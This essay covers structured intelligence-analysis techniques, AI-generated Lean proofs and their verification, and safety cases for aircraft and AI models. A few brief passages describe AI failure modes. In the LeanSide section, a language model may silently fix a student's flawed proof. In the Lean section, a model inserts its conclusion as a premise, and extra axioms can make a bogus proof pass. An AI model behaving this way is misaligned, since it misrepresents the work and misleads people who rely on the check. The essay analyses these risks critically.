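Intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques long before anyone properly tested most of them. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. Only the inconsistent ratings count towards the score, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

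Suppose investigators want to know whether a fire was arson or an accident. Four of five pieces of evidence fit arson very well, but the fifth is highly inconsistent with it, so arson scores −2. Four of the pieces are neutral about an accident and one is mildly inconsistent with it, so the accident scores −1. ACH ranks the accident first because it counts only inconsistent evidence. In a Bayesian network, the four pieces that fit arson would raise the probability of arson.

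ACH also doesn't define "consistent". Some analysts may take it to mean how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and others how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. For Sam the swimmer, a positive test is 95% probable if Sam cheated, but after one positive test the probability that Sam cheated is only 32%.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski, Mandeep Dhami and their colleagues have run several trials of ACH. In one, fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. Half of them had just learned ACH and had to use it. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% in the control group and 177% in the ACH group. Individual probabilities were off by an average of 21 percentage points in the control group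 and 26 in the ACH group. The differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that ACH helped.

The ACH group was much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this didn't make its estimates more accurate, as it should have. The group also made less use of the tribes' sizes, which ACH doesn't prompt analysts to consider.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work and found that those trained in ACH had not followed all its steps. Their colleagues at work are unlikely to follow the steps more closely, because these analysts had only just finished the official training. This weakens the defence that the analysts' execution was at fault rather than the method.

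Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, summarise another experiment, in which people acting as analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. After ACH, their judgements were less consistent with the rules of probability, and the average of the group's answers was less accurate. ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. BARD's Cyberattack problem tests for a similar mistake.

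One objection to these trials is that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases and asked them to decide whether a gang member or a street artist had made the graffiti. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came partly from informants of varying reliability. Participants first said what probability each word meant to them, so the researchers could check each person's later judgements against that person's own interpretation. The ACH group did no better than a control group on any of several tests. ACH users also rated some evidence as favouring one side when it favoured neither, such as a statement that something has a 50% chance of being true.

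These participants were not analysts, and they all worked alone on short puzzles. The evidence that ACH fails to improve probability judgements is fairly strong, but the evidence that it does harm is weaker. No trial compared ACH directly with BARD, but the contrast still suggests that adding steps and tables is not enough to improve judgements. BARD combines evidence by the rules of probability, so a user who enters the right information gets the right answer, whereas ACH can rank the wrong hypothesis first even when every rating is reasonable.

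### How reliably people score reasoning

The US intelligence community has its own scale for rating reports. It covers nine standards, such as expressing uncertainty properly, considering alternatives and arguing clearly, most of them with four levels from "poor" to "excellent". van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, reviews its weaknesses. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issued the scale.)

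His research group had 15 raters use a slightly shortened version on 64 reports from CREATE problems, after two hours of training. The reliability of a single rater's score was 0.37, which is poor on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. With three raters, dropping the standard on charts and other visuals improved reliability almost as much as adding three more raters. The official procedure also uses three people, but two of them agree on a rating and the third checks it.

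Raters can agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Some of the 15 raters said that the scale encouraged box-ticking. For example, a report should distinguish information from assumptions, but a tired rater may only check that it has a passage labelled "assumptions", without checking whether those are the assumptions the argument depends on. Marking rubrics for students carry the same risk. So does software with report templates, which could help people produce the right labels without improving their reasoning.

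There is no independent measure of quality to compare the scale with. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* came closest by comparing ratings on the scale with the judgements of the SWARM group's own experts. The ratings and judgements broadly agreed, though they could share the same mistake.

A total score can hide a fatal flaw. If a report scores 3 on seven standards and 0 for logic, adding the scores still gives it 21 out of 24. Van Gelder discusses alternatives, such as requiring a minimum score for logic or multiplying the scores, but multiplication would give an otherwise excellent report zero if it lacked a chart. The SWARM group itself used overall scores in some of its studies.

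Marcoci and colleagues tried a simpler method, showing raters two written answers to the same problem and asking which was better justified. The problems had correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers judged better justified were also more accurate. When one answer was more accurate, 218 online workers chose its reasoning 68% of the time, and six experts with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning chose it 78% of the time. The experts' median decision took about 14 seconds.

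The one exception was a problem about updating probabilities. Only 7% of the teams' answers to it were correct, and the experts picked the more accurate answer 45% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The 45% figure is uncertain because so few answers were correct, but it suggests that even experts can't rely on how convincing an argument looks when the problem is of the kind BARD was built for. The BARD researchers had good reason to use problems with known answers, although such problems are less like real intelligence work.

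### The case against putting numbers on every claim

BARD needs a probability for every combination of causes that it models. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that people are sometimes uncomfortable giving exact probabilities, even after hearing that nobody will treat the numbers as precise. The discomfort is partly justified, because a full table for an event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 32 probabilities, and an analyst may have good evidence for only a few of them.

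The results can also look more precise than they are. BARD's probability for Sam the swimmer, once the medicine is known, is 49.24%. But whoever built the network had to supply a figure for how often M879 triggers a positive test, because the problem states only that it can. If the medicine hardly ever did so, the probability would stay near 96%. If it always did, the tests would provide no evidence and the probability would return to 1%, the rate for swimmers in general.

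A program also cannot account for a possibility that nobody has entered. A network about Iraq's weapons would have assigned a high probability to the wrong answer if it had no variable for whether the informant Curveball was lying. BARD relies on the other members of the team to notice such an omission.

*Individuals vs. BARD* replies to the general worry by comparing the network to a calculator. It works out what people's beliefs imply but doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are true. Someone who reads the same file and declares Sam guilty must also be assuming something about the medicine. The network makes that assumption visible, so other people can change it and see whether it matters. In Sam's case it doesn't, because a ban requires a probability of 98% and the two positive tests don't reach that level even if the medicine has no effect.

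Using words instead of numbers leaves the same problem, because words for probability are hard to combine. In US intelligence reports, "very likely" means 80% to 95%. If a conclusion requires two independent claims and each is very likely, the probability that both are true is between 64% and 90%. The conclusion may therefore not be "very likely", but readers can't tell that from the words alone.

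Writing probabilities as numbers also makes mistakes easier to see. The British analysts gave four competing possibilities a total of more than 150%, which nobody would have known if they had written only "likely" and "unlikely". When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 percentage points to 15. A similar adjustment also reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities from 33 points to 21, so it corrects a mistake in arithmetic without adding knowledge about the detainee.

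A reasonable compromise is to use ranges where the evidence is vague. BARD has tools for collecting such estimates and can display probabilities as words or numbers. But the trial supplied exact figures, so it did not test whether teams can produce good estimates or combine vague ones well. The argument for numbers is strongest when a decision depends on a threshold, as in Sam's case, and people can check whether any plausible estimate would change the decision.

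### REASON and automatic comments on drafts

IARPA's next programme in this area, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), required still less of analysts. Steven Rieber, a former philosophy professor who managed both programmes, said in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* that structured techniques tend to take more time than busy analysts have. With REASON, an analyst would write a draft as usual and press a button for comments.

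The comments would point to evidence that the analyst had missed, including evidence against the report's conclusion, and identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. In Rieber's example, an analyst learns of a contrary report and lowers the stated confidence in a judgement. IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's official page, compares the technology to an automated grammar checker. Rieber considered the problem harder than grammar checking because real-life reasoning about complex issues lacks the formal rules that grammar has.

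The main difference from BARD is that anyone can check a BARD network's probability updates against the rules of probability, while a comment such as "this inference is weak" can't be checked that way. According to HSToday, the programme defined strong reasoning as reasoning that "logically substantiates the judgments" in a report, but people would still have to decide whether a particular passage does so, and the studies of rating show that they often disagree.

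IARPA did not want REASON to write reports. In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Rieber argued that a system that wrote reports would have to be almost perfect, and he thought machines capable of replacing expert analysts were still a long way off. He expected analysts to use REASON's valuable suggestions and discard the rest. Checking that assumption would take a test with planted errors.

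The plan included an independent team to evaluate whether the software led to better reports. As of August 2026, IARPA's page listed no research teams or results, and no results appear to have been published elsewhere. The work may be unfinished. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases were planned to last 42 months in total, so the full programme could not have been completed before November 2026.

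## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked in Lean

People often disagree about whether a passage in an intelligence report is well reasoned, but mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as a step in a proof. A program can therefore check an entire proof, as long as someone writes out every step. Until recently, writing out the steps was slow work for experts. Thomas Hales and a team, for example, spent more than a decade formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack oranges (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*). In 2026, language models wrote formal proofs of some of the best-known theorems in mathematics, including several that nobody had proved before.

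### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose it is raining and cold. It follows that it is cold and raining. In the proof assistant Lean, the general form of this inference takes one line:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. A and B can be any two claims, h is a proof of "A and B", and the conclusion is "B and A". The proof comes after `:=`. Lean treats h as a pair made up of a proof of A (h.1) and a proof of B (h.2). The angle brackets form a new pair with the two proofs in the opposite order.

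The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the proof against the statement. The statement requires a proof of B followed by a proof of A, and the proof supplies both in that order. If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof because it gave a proof of A where the statement required a proof of B.

The proof of a deep theorem contains a vast number of such pieces, but the kernel checks them all by the same few rules. Authors rarely write every piece themselves. They use search programs for the routine steps. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that people no longer need to write Lean code at all, because AI can generate it. None of these tools has to be trustworthy, since the kernel checks whatever they produce. Isabelle, in which researchers verified the contradiction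 in Gödel's axioms, works on the same principle.

### What the reader still has to check

Lean's kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out when OpenAI released an earlier set of results in August.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows what this involves. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. In Lean, it looks roughly like this:

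```
theorem fermat (n a b c : Nat) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Every condition in the statement matters. For example, without `a > 0` the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The reader also has to know how Lean defines the terms in the statement, which here are only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's formal proof defines many more advanced objects, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them. Even if one of those definitions were unusual, the kernel would still have confirmed that the theorem follows.

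An author can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone could add Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, much as GPT-5 added the conclusion to its premises in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so this trick is easy to detect. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

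Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean display check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are a good reason to check important proofs again with separate software. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that two external checkers accepted its proof.

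Readers of a proof checked in Lean still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The work this takes depends mainly on the statement and little on the length of the proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups. If the formal version defined one of these groups incorrectly, Lean would have checked a slightly different theorem.

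### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The equation *n* − 1 + 1 = *n*, which holds in ordinary arithmetic, fails in Lean when *n* is the natural number 0. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction among them never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0 and the left side equals 1. An author who tries to prove the equation for all natural numbers will get stuck and probably discover the problem. Adding the condition that *n* is greater than 0 would solve it, as would using the integers, which include negative numbers.

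It's worse when the same quirk makes a statement easier to prove. In ordinary arithmetic, no number stays the same when someone subtracts 1 from it. Yet Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem strange : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The proof uses 0 as the example, and `rfl` makes Lean calculate both sides and check that they are equal. If a mistranslation makes a statement too strong, the author usually can't prove it, but a statement that is too weak can produce an apparent success. When an AI system tries thousands of problems, weakened statements will therefore tend to be overrepresented among the ones it solves.

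Something similar happened in November 2025 with problem 124 on a website that collects questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which

$$\frac{1}{3-1} + \frac{1}{4-1} + \frac{1}{7-1} \ge 1$$

It asks whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power used at most once. As written, the problem allowed 1 as a power of each number, since 3⁰, 4⁰ and 7⁰ are all 1. In order, the available powers are then

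1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, so the sums have no gaps. The three 1s produce every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, and adding the 4 extends it to 10. The condition on the fractions guarantees that the pattern continues forever.

Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a short proof of this kind and wrote it in Lean. The proof was correct, but it did not answer a harder question that Erdős and three colleagues had asked in 1996. That version excludes the 1s and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. Without the 1s, the sums have gaps from the start and the simple argument fails. It is somewhat unclear which version Erdős meant in his later papers.

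In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 2,000 pairs in which a formal statement did not match the original, and sorted the errors into 28 kinds. Some come from Lean's own conventions, such as subtraction that stops at zero. Others could occur in any formal language, such as a missing condition or "for every" in place of "there is". The researchers then had a language model plant errors in correct statements. Of about 70,000 altered versions, 56,673 compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as properly written. Compiling is therefore almost no evidence that a translation is faithful.

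They also trained a model to detect these errors. It scored 0.88 at judging whether a statement matched the original, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed errors and false alarms lower the score. It supplied the right correction 73% of the time. But because the researchers planted the errors, their results don't show how often automatic translation goes wrong in normal use. When choosing clean examples, they left out two of the most popular standard test sets, MiniF2F and ProofNet, because experts had found significant numbers of mismatched statements in them.

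How often a translation goes wrong also depends on the system. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that a May 2026 paper from Meta described a formalisation of 26 textbooks, and that the formalisation turned out to contain many errors. By the autumn, independent experts were satisfied with much larger projects from Anthropic and the company Axiom Math.

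### Lean feedback for students

Students could benefit from a program that checks each line of their homework, but few know Lean. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets undergraduates write proofs in ordinary language. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models resolve ambiguous wording, split the proof into small steps, translate the steps into Lean and try to prove them. The system then translates the result back into ordinary language. Steps that Lean verifies turn green, and the others turn yellow with an explanation.

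LeanSide has to translate a student's proof without correcting it. A language model may quietly repair a flawed proof while translating it, and the student would then get credit for reasoning the model supplied. Students can click on a step to see how it was translated and check that the translation matches what they meant. Assumptions always turn green, even ones the problem doesn't allow, because a student is free to assume anything.

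Guo and colleagues studied 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment to see whether students used the feedback to revise their proofs, which features helped them and where they got stuck. Students using any such system see a language model's description of the Lean code rather than the code, which is a weak point. Wang and colleagues note that translating a formal statement back into ordinary language can hide an error, because the second translation may make a wrong formal statement look like the original. LeanSide lets students open the Lean code, but it is designed for people who can't read Lean.

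### Large proofs in 2026

The companies describe their projects in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the two accounts from Anthropic, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The first project in the table produced new results, while the others formalised theorems that mathematicians had already proved.

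| Project | Time | AI agents | Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new results released on 6 October | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result, on average | Usually one | For some of the results |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem, August | 11 days | Dozens | 13 million lines |
| Anthropic, Fermat's Last Theorem again, announced in November | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | One-seventh as long |
| Axiom, classification of finite simple groups, October | 24 days | Dozens | 43.1 million lines |

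OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers use fast methods that get close to the best answer. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method is as hard as solving a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post published the day after the release, that the proof came with a Lean version.

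*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced most of the results by giving one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. As of 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Readers also had to check the reasoning in the results without Lean proofs, some of which "could have issues", according to an OpenAI warning quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release.

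By late October, OpenAI was formalising some proofs very soon after finding them. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A model found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many claims that computers cannot solve particular problems quickly. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that people still had to check what the formal statement meant.

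Anthropic's agents started from a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Wiles had announced a proof two years earlier, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to fix, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. For the formal version, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested what to work on next. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They did better with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could see which statements were ready to prove.

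Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked informally whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the third day, one agent abandoned a planned argument after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim about the denominators of certain coefficients. Lean would never have accepted a proof of that claim, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time looking for one. The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving an important theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

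Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem over five years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he reports that he compiled Anthropic's code, ran a separate checking tool on it and found no problem. He also explains that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. An earlier formalisation by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes, so the two together prove the whole theorem.

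No researcher directed the 1,000 agents in Anthropic's second run, but they had a head start. Martin reports that they received 60 statements to prove (59 of them intermediate milestones), the definitions these used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. Comparing the two runs' times therefore doesn't fairly measure how much faster the agents had become.

### Errors in the published record

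Axiom's project revealed more about the reliability of human proofs. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors to the formal version in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They gave the AI agents an initial plan based on the published literature, and Axiom's staff directed the work.

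Most of the errors found were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also counted 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published proofs that its team had to resolve. Quanta Magazine gives a different count, 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, traces it to a claim in a proof that John Walter published in 1986. The claim is false for the group PSL₂(49), which made Walter's argument for the theorem invalid, although the theorem itself is true. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to fill the gap with a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976.

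Buzzard expects formalisation to expose other weak points, especially where papers rely on results supposedly "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down. A human reviewer may accept such a step because a respected colleague does, but Lean requires a proof or an explicit axiom.

### Verified software

The same method can prove that a program has a particular property. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs about the security of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Sometimes Claude had to fix bugs first, because the original code didn't have the desired property. Such work used to take a huge amount of expert labor, such as the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

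Each proof covers only the property in its specification, the formal description of what the software should do. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The theorem doesn't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and it doesn't rule out wrong answers, because a program can calculate a sum incorrectly without any memory error.

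A proof that a library has no memory errors is valuable, because attackers often exploit such errors and ordinary tests can try only some of the possible inputs. But a customer who hears that the library is "verified" may assume that it has no bugs of any kind. Someone has to read the specification to find out what the proof guarantees.

### Whether people need to understand a checked proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, tried to read OpenAI's proof on the evening of its release. In messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz compared it to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper uses earlier results without explaining why they apply despite known obstacles, and many of its citations are irrelevant. The proof centres on a strange new code with a recursive construction. Moshkovitz still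 suspects that a proof based on a more natural code may exist.

Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 results yet. The Lean proof makes people confident that the Unique Games Conjecture is true, but researchers also want to know *why* it is true, so they can use the ideas elsewhere. They won't learn this if they stop once Lean's kernel has checked the proof. The rush to publish first may make it harder to stay with a problem long enough to understand it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

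One reply is that mathematicians already relied on proofs that no single person fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups. But the mathematicians who proved it understood their own parts, and others could ask them questions. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, there was no human author to ask.

One argument for automatic checking is that it gives people more time for interpretation. Buzzard thinks it will make reviewing papers far less painful, and Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI helps them check and develop. But people still have to do the interpreting. Buzzard says mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's theorem from Anthropic's formalisation, because it followed an argument they already trusted. His own project also includes an interactive guide to the modern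 proof for human readers, and he doubts Anthropic will write one. The companies accept part of this criticism. Anthropic doesn't want formal proofs to replace readable explanations, though it thinks they may be the only way to keep up with the number of AI results. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

AI can also help explain its own proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve. Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Lean had checked the formal proof but not this explanation, so a reader who relies on such answers could still misunderstand why the theorem is true.

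## Safety cases for aircraft and AI models

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised and defensible argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Companies have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their models. Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, but most premises in a safety case are about the physical world, so people have to check them.

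### How the Nimrod case missed the fire risk

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes of the accident. His 2009 Nimrod Review concluded that fuel had most likely escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. The original design put the pipe close to fuel tanks, a later cooling system kept it hot for more of each flight, and the refuelling equipment added a new way for fuel to escape.

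The safety case should have caught this combination. The aerospace company BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

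Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had presented its part as complete while leaving more than 40% of the hazards "open" and about another 30% "unclassified". The ministry's team then had to rate the unfinished hazards, and rated the danger from the hot pipe as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. None of the three organisations that nominally examined the case had properly examined the hazard that destroyed XV230.

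Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw the safety case as paperwork, so they had little reason to look for evidence that it wasn't.

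Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a fleet has made 10,000 flights without a fatal fire. If the true risk were one fatal fire in every 3,300 flights, there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record, so it can't firmly rule out a risk that high. The record also describes the aircraft as they were before engineers modified them and their parts aged.

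The finished document may also have done harm. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the document gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. It also quotes Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a rail crash, as saying that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk". Haddon-Cave similarly said in a speech to the oil industry, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the Nimrod case had produced a large amount of paper and missed obvious risks.

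### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case looks much like the argument maps that the Princeton students drew, with evidence added at the bottom. A very small one for an invented patrol aircraft might read:

```
CLAIM: The aircraft is acceptably safe for sea patrols.
  BECAUSE
    1. A fuel fire is acceptably unlikely.
         BECAUSE
           1a. Leaking fuel cannot reach a pipe hot enough to ignite it.
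                 EVIDENCE: inspections of every bay with a hot pipe
    2. A crash after an engine failure is acceptably unlikely.
                 EVIDENCE: test flights with one engine shut down
  ASSUMING
    3. No other hazard adds a serious risk.
    4. The aircraft does not refuel in flight.
```

A reviewer has to check that the inspection reports support claim 1a, that claim 1a supports claim 1, and that claims 1 and 2, together with the assumptions, support the claim at the top. Someone also has to confirm that the assumptions are true and will stay true. If the air force later fits refuelling equipment, assumption 4 becomes false, and the old inspections may no longer show that fuel can't reach the pipe.

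"Acceptably" also needs a definition, such as a maximum number of fatal accidents per million flying hours. Otherwise the manufacturer and the crew could agree with the top claim but mean different things by it, like the regulator and the patient in the drug example.

### Whether stricter logic would help

In this sketch, claim 1 doesn't strictly follow from claim 1a, because leaking fuel could miss every hot pipe and still catch fire from an electrical spark. The engineers also need the claim "nothing else on the aircraft can ignite leaking fuel", and evidence for it.

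Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want engineers to close such gaps wherever they can. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), recommends an argument in ordinary language whose steps are mostly deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. It allows weaker steps only when necessary. People still judge whether the evidence supports the lowest claims, because logic can't show that an inspector looked in the right place. Rushby took a similar approach to Anselm's argument, using a program to look for premises that beg the question.

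Bloomfield and Rushby also ask engineers to search for defeaters and record how they answered each one. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a mechanic finding fuel on one of the hot pipes. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, the inspectors may have looked at the bays only on the ground, when no fuel was flowing in from a tanker. Engineers can look for defeaters by writing a countercase, the best available argument that the claim is wrong. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. On the Nimrod project, a countercase arguing that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe would have given someone the job of doubting that the aircraft was safe anyway.

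*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument that an AI model can't help criminals do serious harm through hacking. Each step in the argument splits a claim into parts, replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, or connects a claim to evidence. One defeater the paper suggests is that part of the argument covers only monetary harm. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers could kill patients without costing much money. In deductive form, the argument would need a premise that all serious harm is monetary, and a reader would be more likely to object.

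Some steps also depend on a theory from outside the case, such as the theory that a model's score on a hacking test predicts what it can do against real companies. The safety case then has to show that the theory suits the purpose and that the engineers applied it correctly, which can be harder than running the test.

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Patrick Graydon, who later joined NASA, surveyed the literature and concluded that it was not clear that writing safety arguments in formal logic improves them, or that the benefit justifies the cost. Engineers can sometimes prove that code meets a formal specification, but this doesn't mean that the safety argument about the code would also benefit from being formalised. Formal notation could even make a safety case worse by excluding people who can't read logic, such as a mechanic who knows that the seals leak and could otherwise object.

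This objection applies more strongly to symbols than to Bloomfield and Rushby's deductive steps in ordinary language. But they too lack direct evidence that reviewers find more errors in a case written their way. Deductive steps would also not have been enough for the Nimrod, because a valid argument could still have contained the false premise "the risk from the hot pipe is tolerable". The search for defeaters seems the more useful half of their proposal, because the Nimrod's biggest problem was that people did not look hard enough for them.

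Other researchers have proposed calculating a number for confidence in a safety case from the strength of each piece of evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such methods by changing details in the examples that the methods' inventors had published. Rushby (2017) reports that every method could then produce implausible results.

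Rushby's explanation is that all 12 treat the case as a collection of evidence and ignore the logic connecting it. In the sketch above, excellent evidence about engines can't make up for a likely fuel fire, because the top claim needs both claim 1 and claim 2. But a method that averaged the two would still give the case a decent score. Van Gelder found the same problem in ratings of intelligence reports, where a report with no logic could earn most of the points.

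### Fallacies in real safety cases

Other safety cases also contain poor reasoning, though the Nimrod case may be unusually bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and called the frequency of fallacies in them significant. The mistakes followed common themes, so they compiled a list for engineers to use when writing safety cases and for regulators to use when reviewing them.

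A program that checks logical form would miss many such mistakes. Suppose an engineer writes, "No crew has reported a leak, so there are no leaks." As in the drug example, adding a premise, "crews report every leak", makes the argument valid. Formalising the argument helps only if it leads someone who knows how crews fill in their logs to read that premise and reject it.

Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are across industry. The researchers used their own judgement of what counted as a fallacy and examined finished documents, so the study can't show how many of the mistakes an ordinary reviewer would have caught. An experiment with planted flaws could measure that, and giving half the reviewers a formal version could also settle the dispute about logic.

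### Language models as authors and critics

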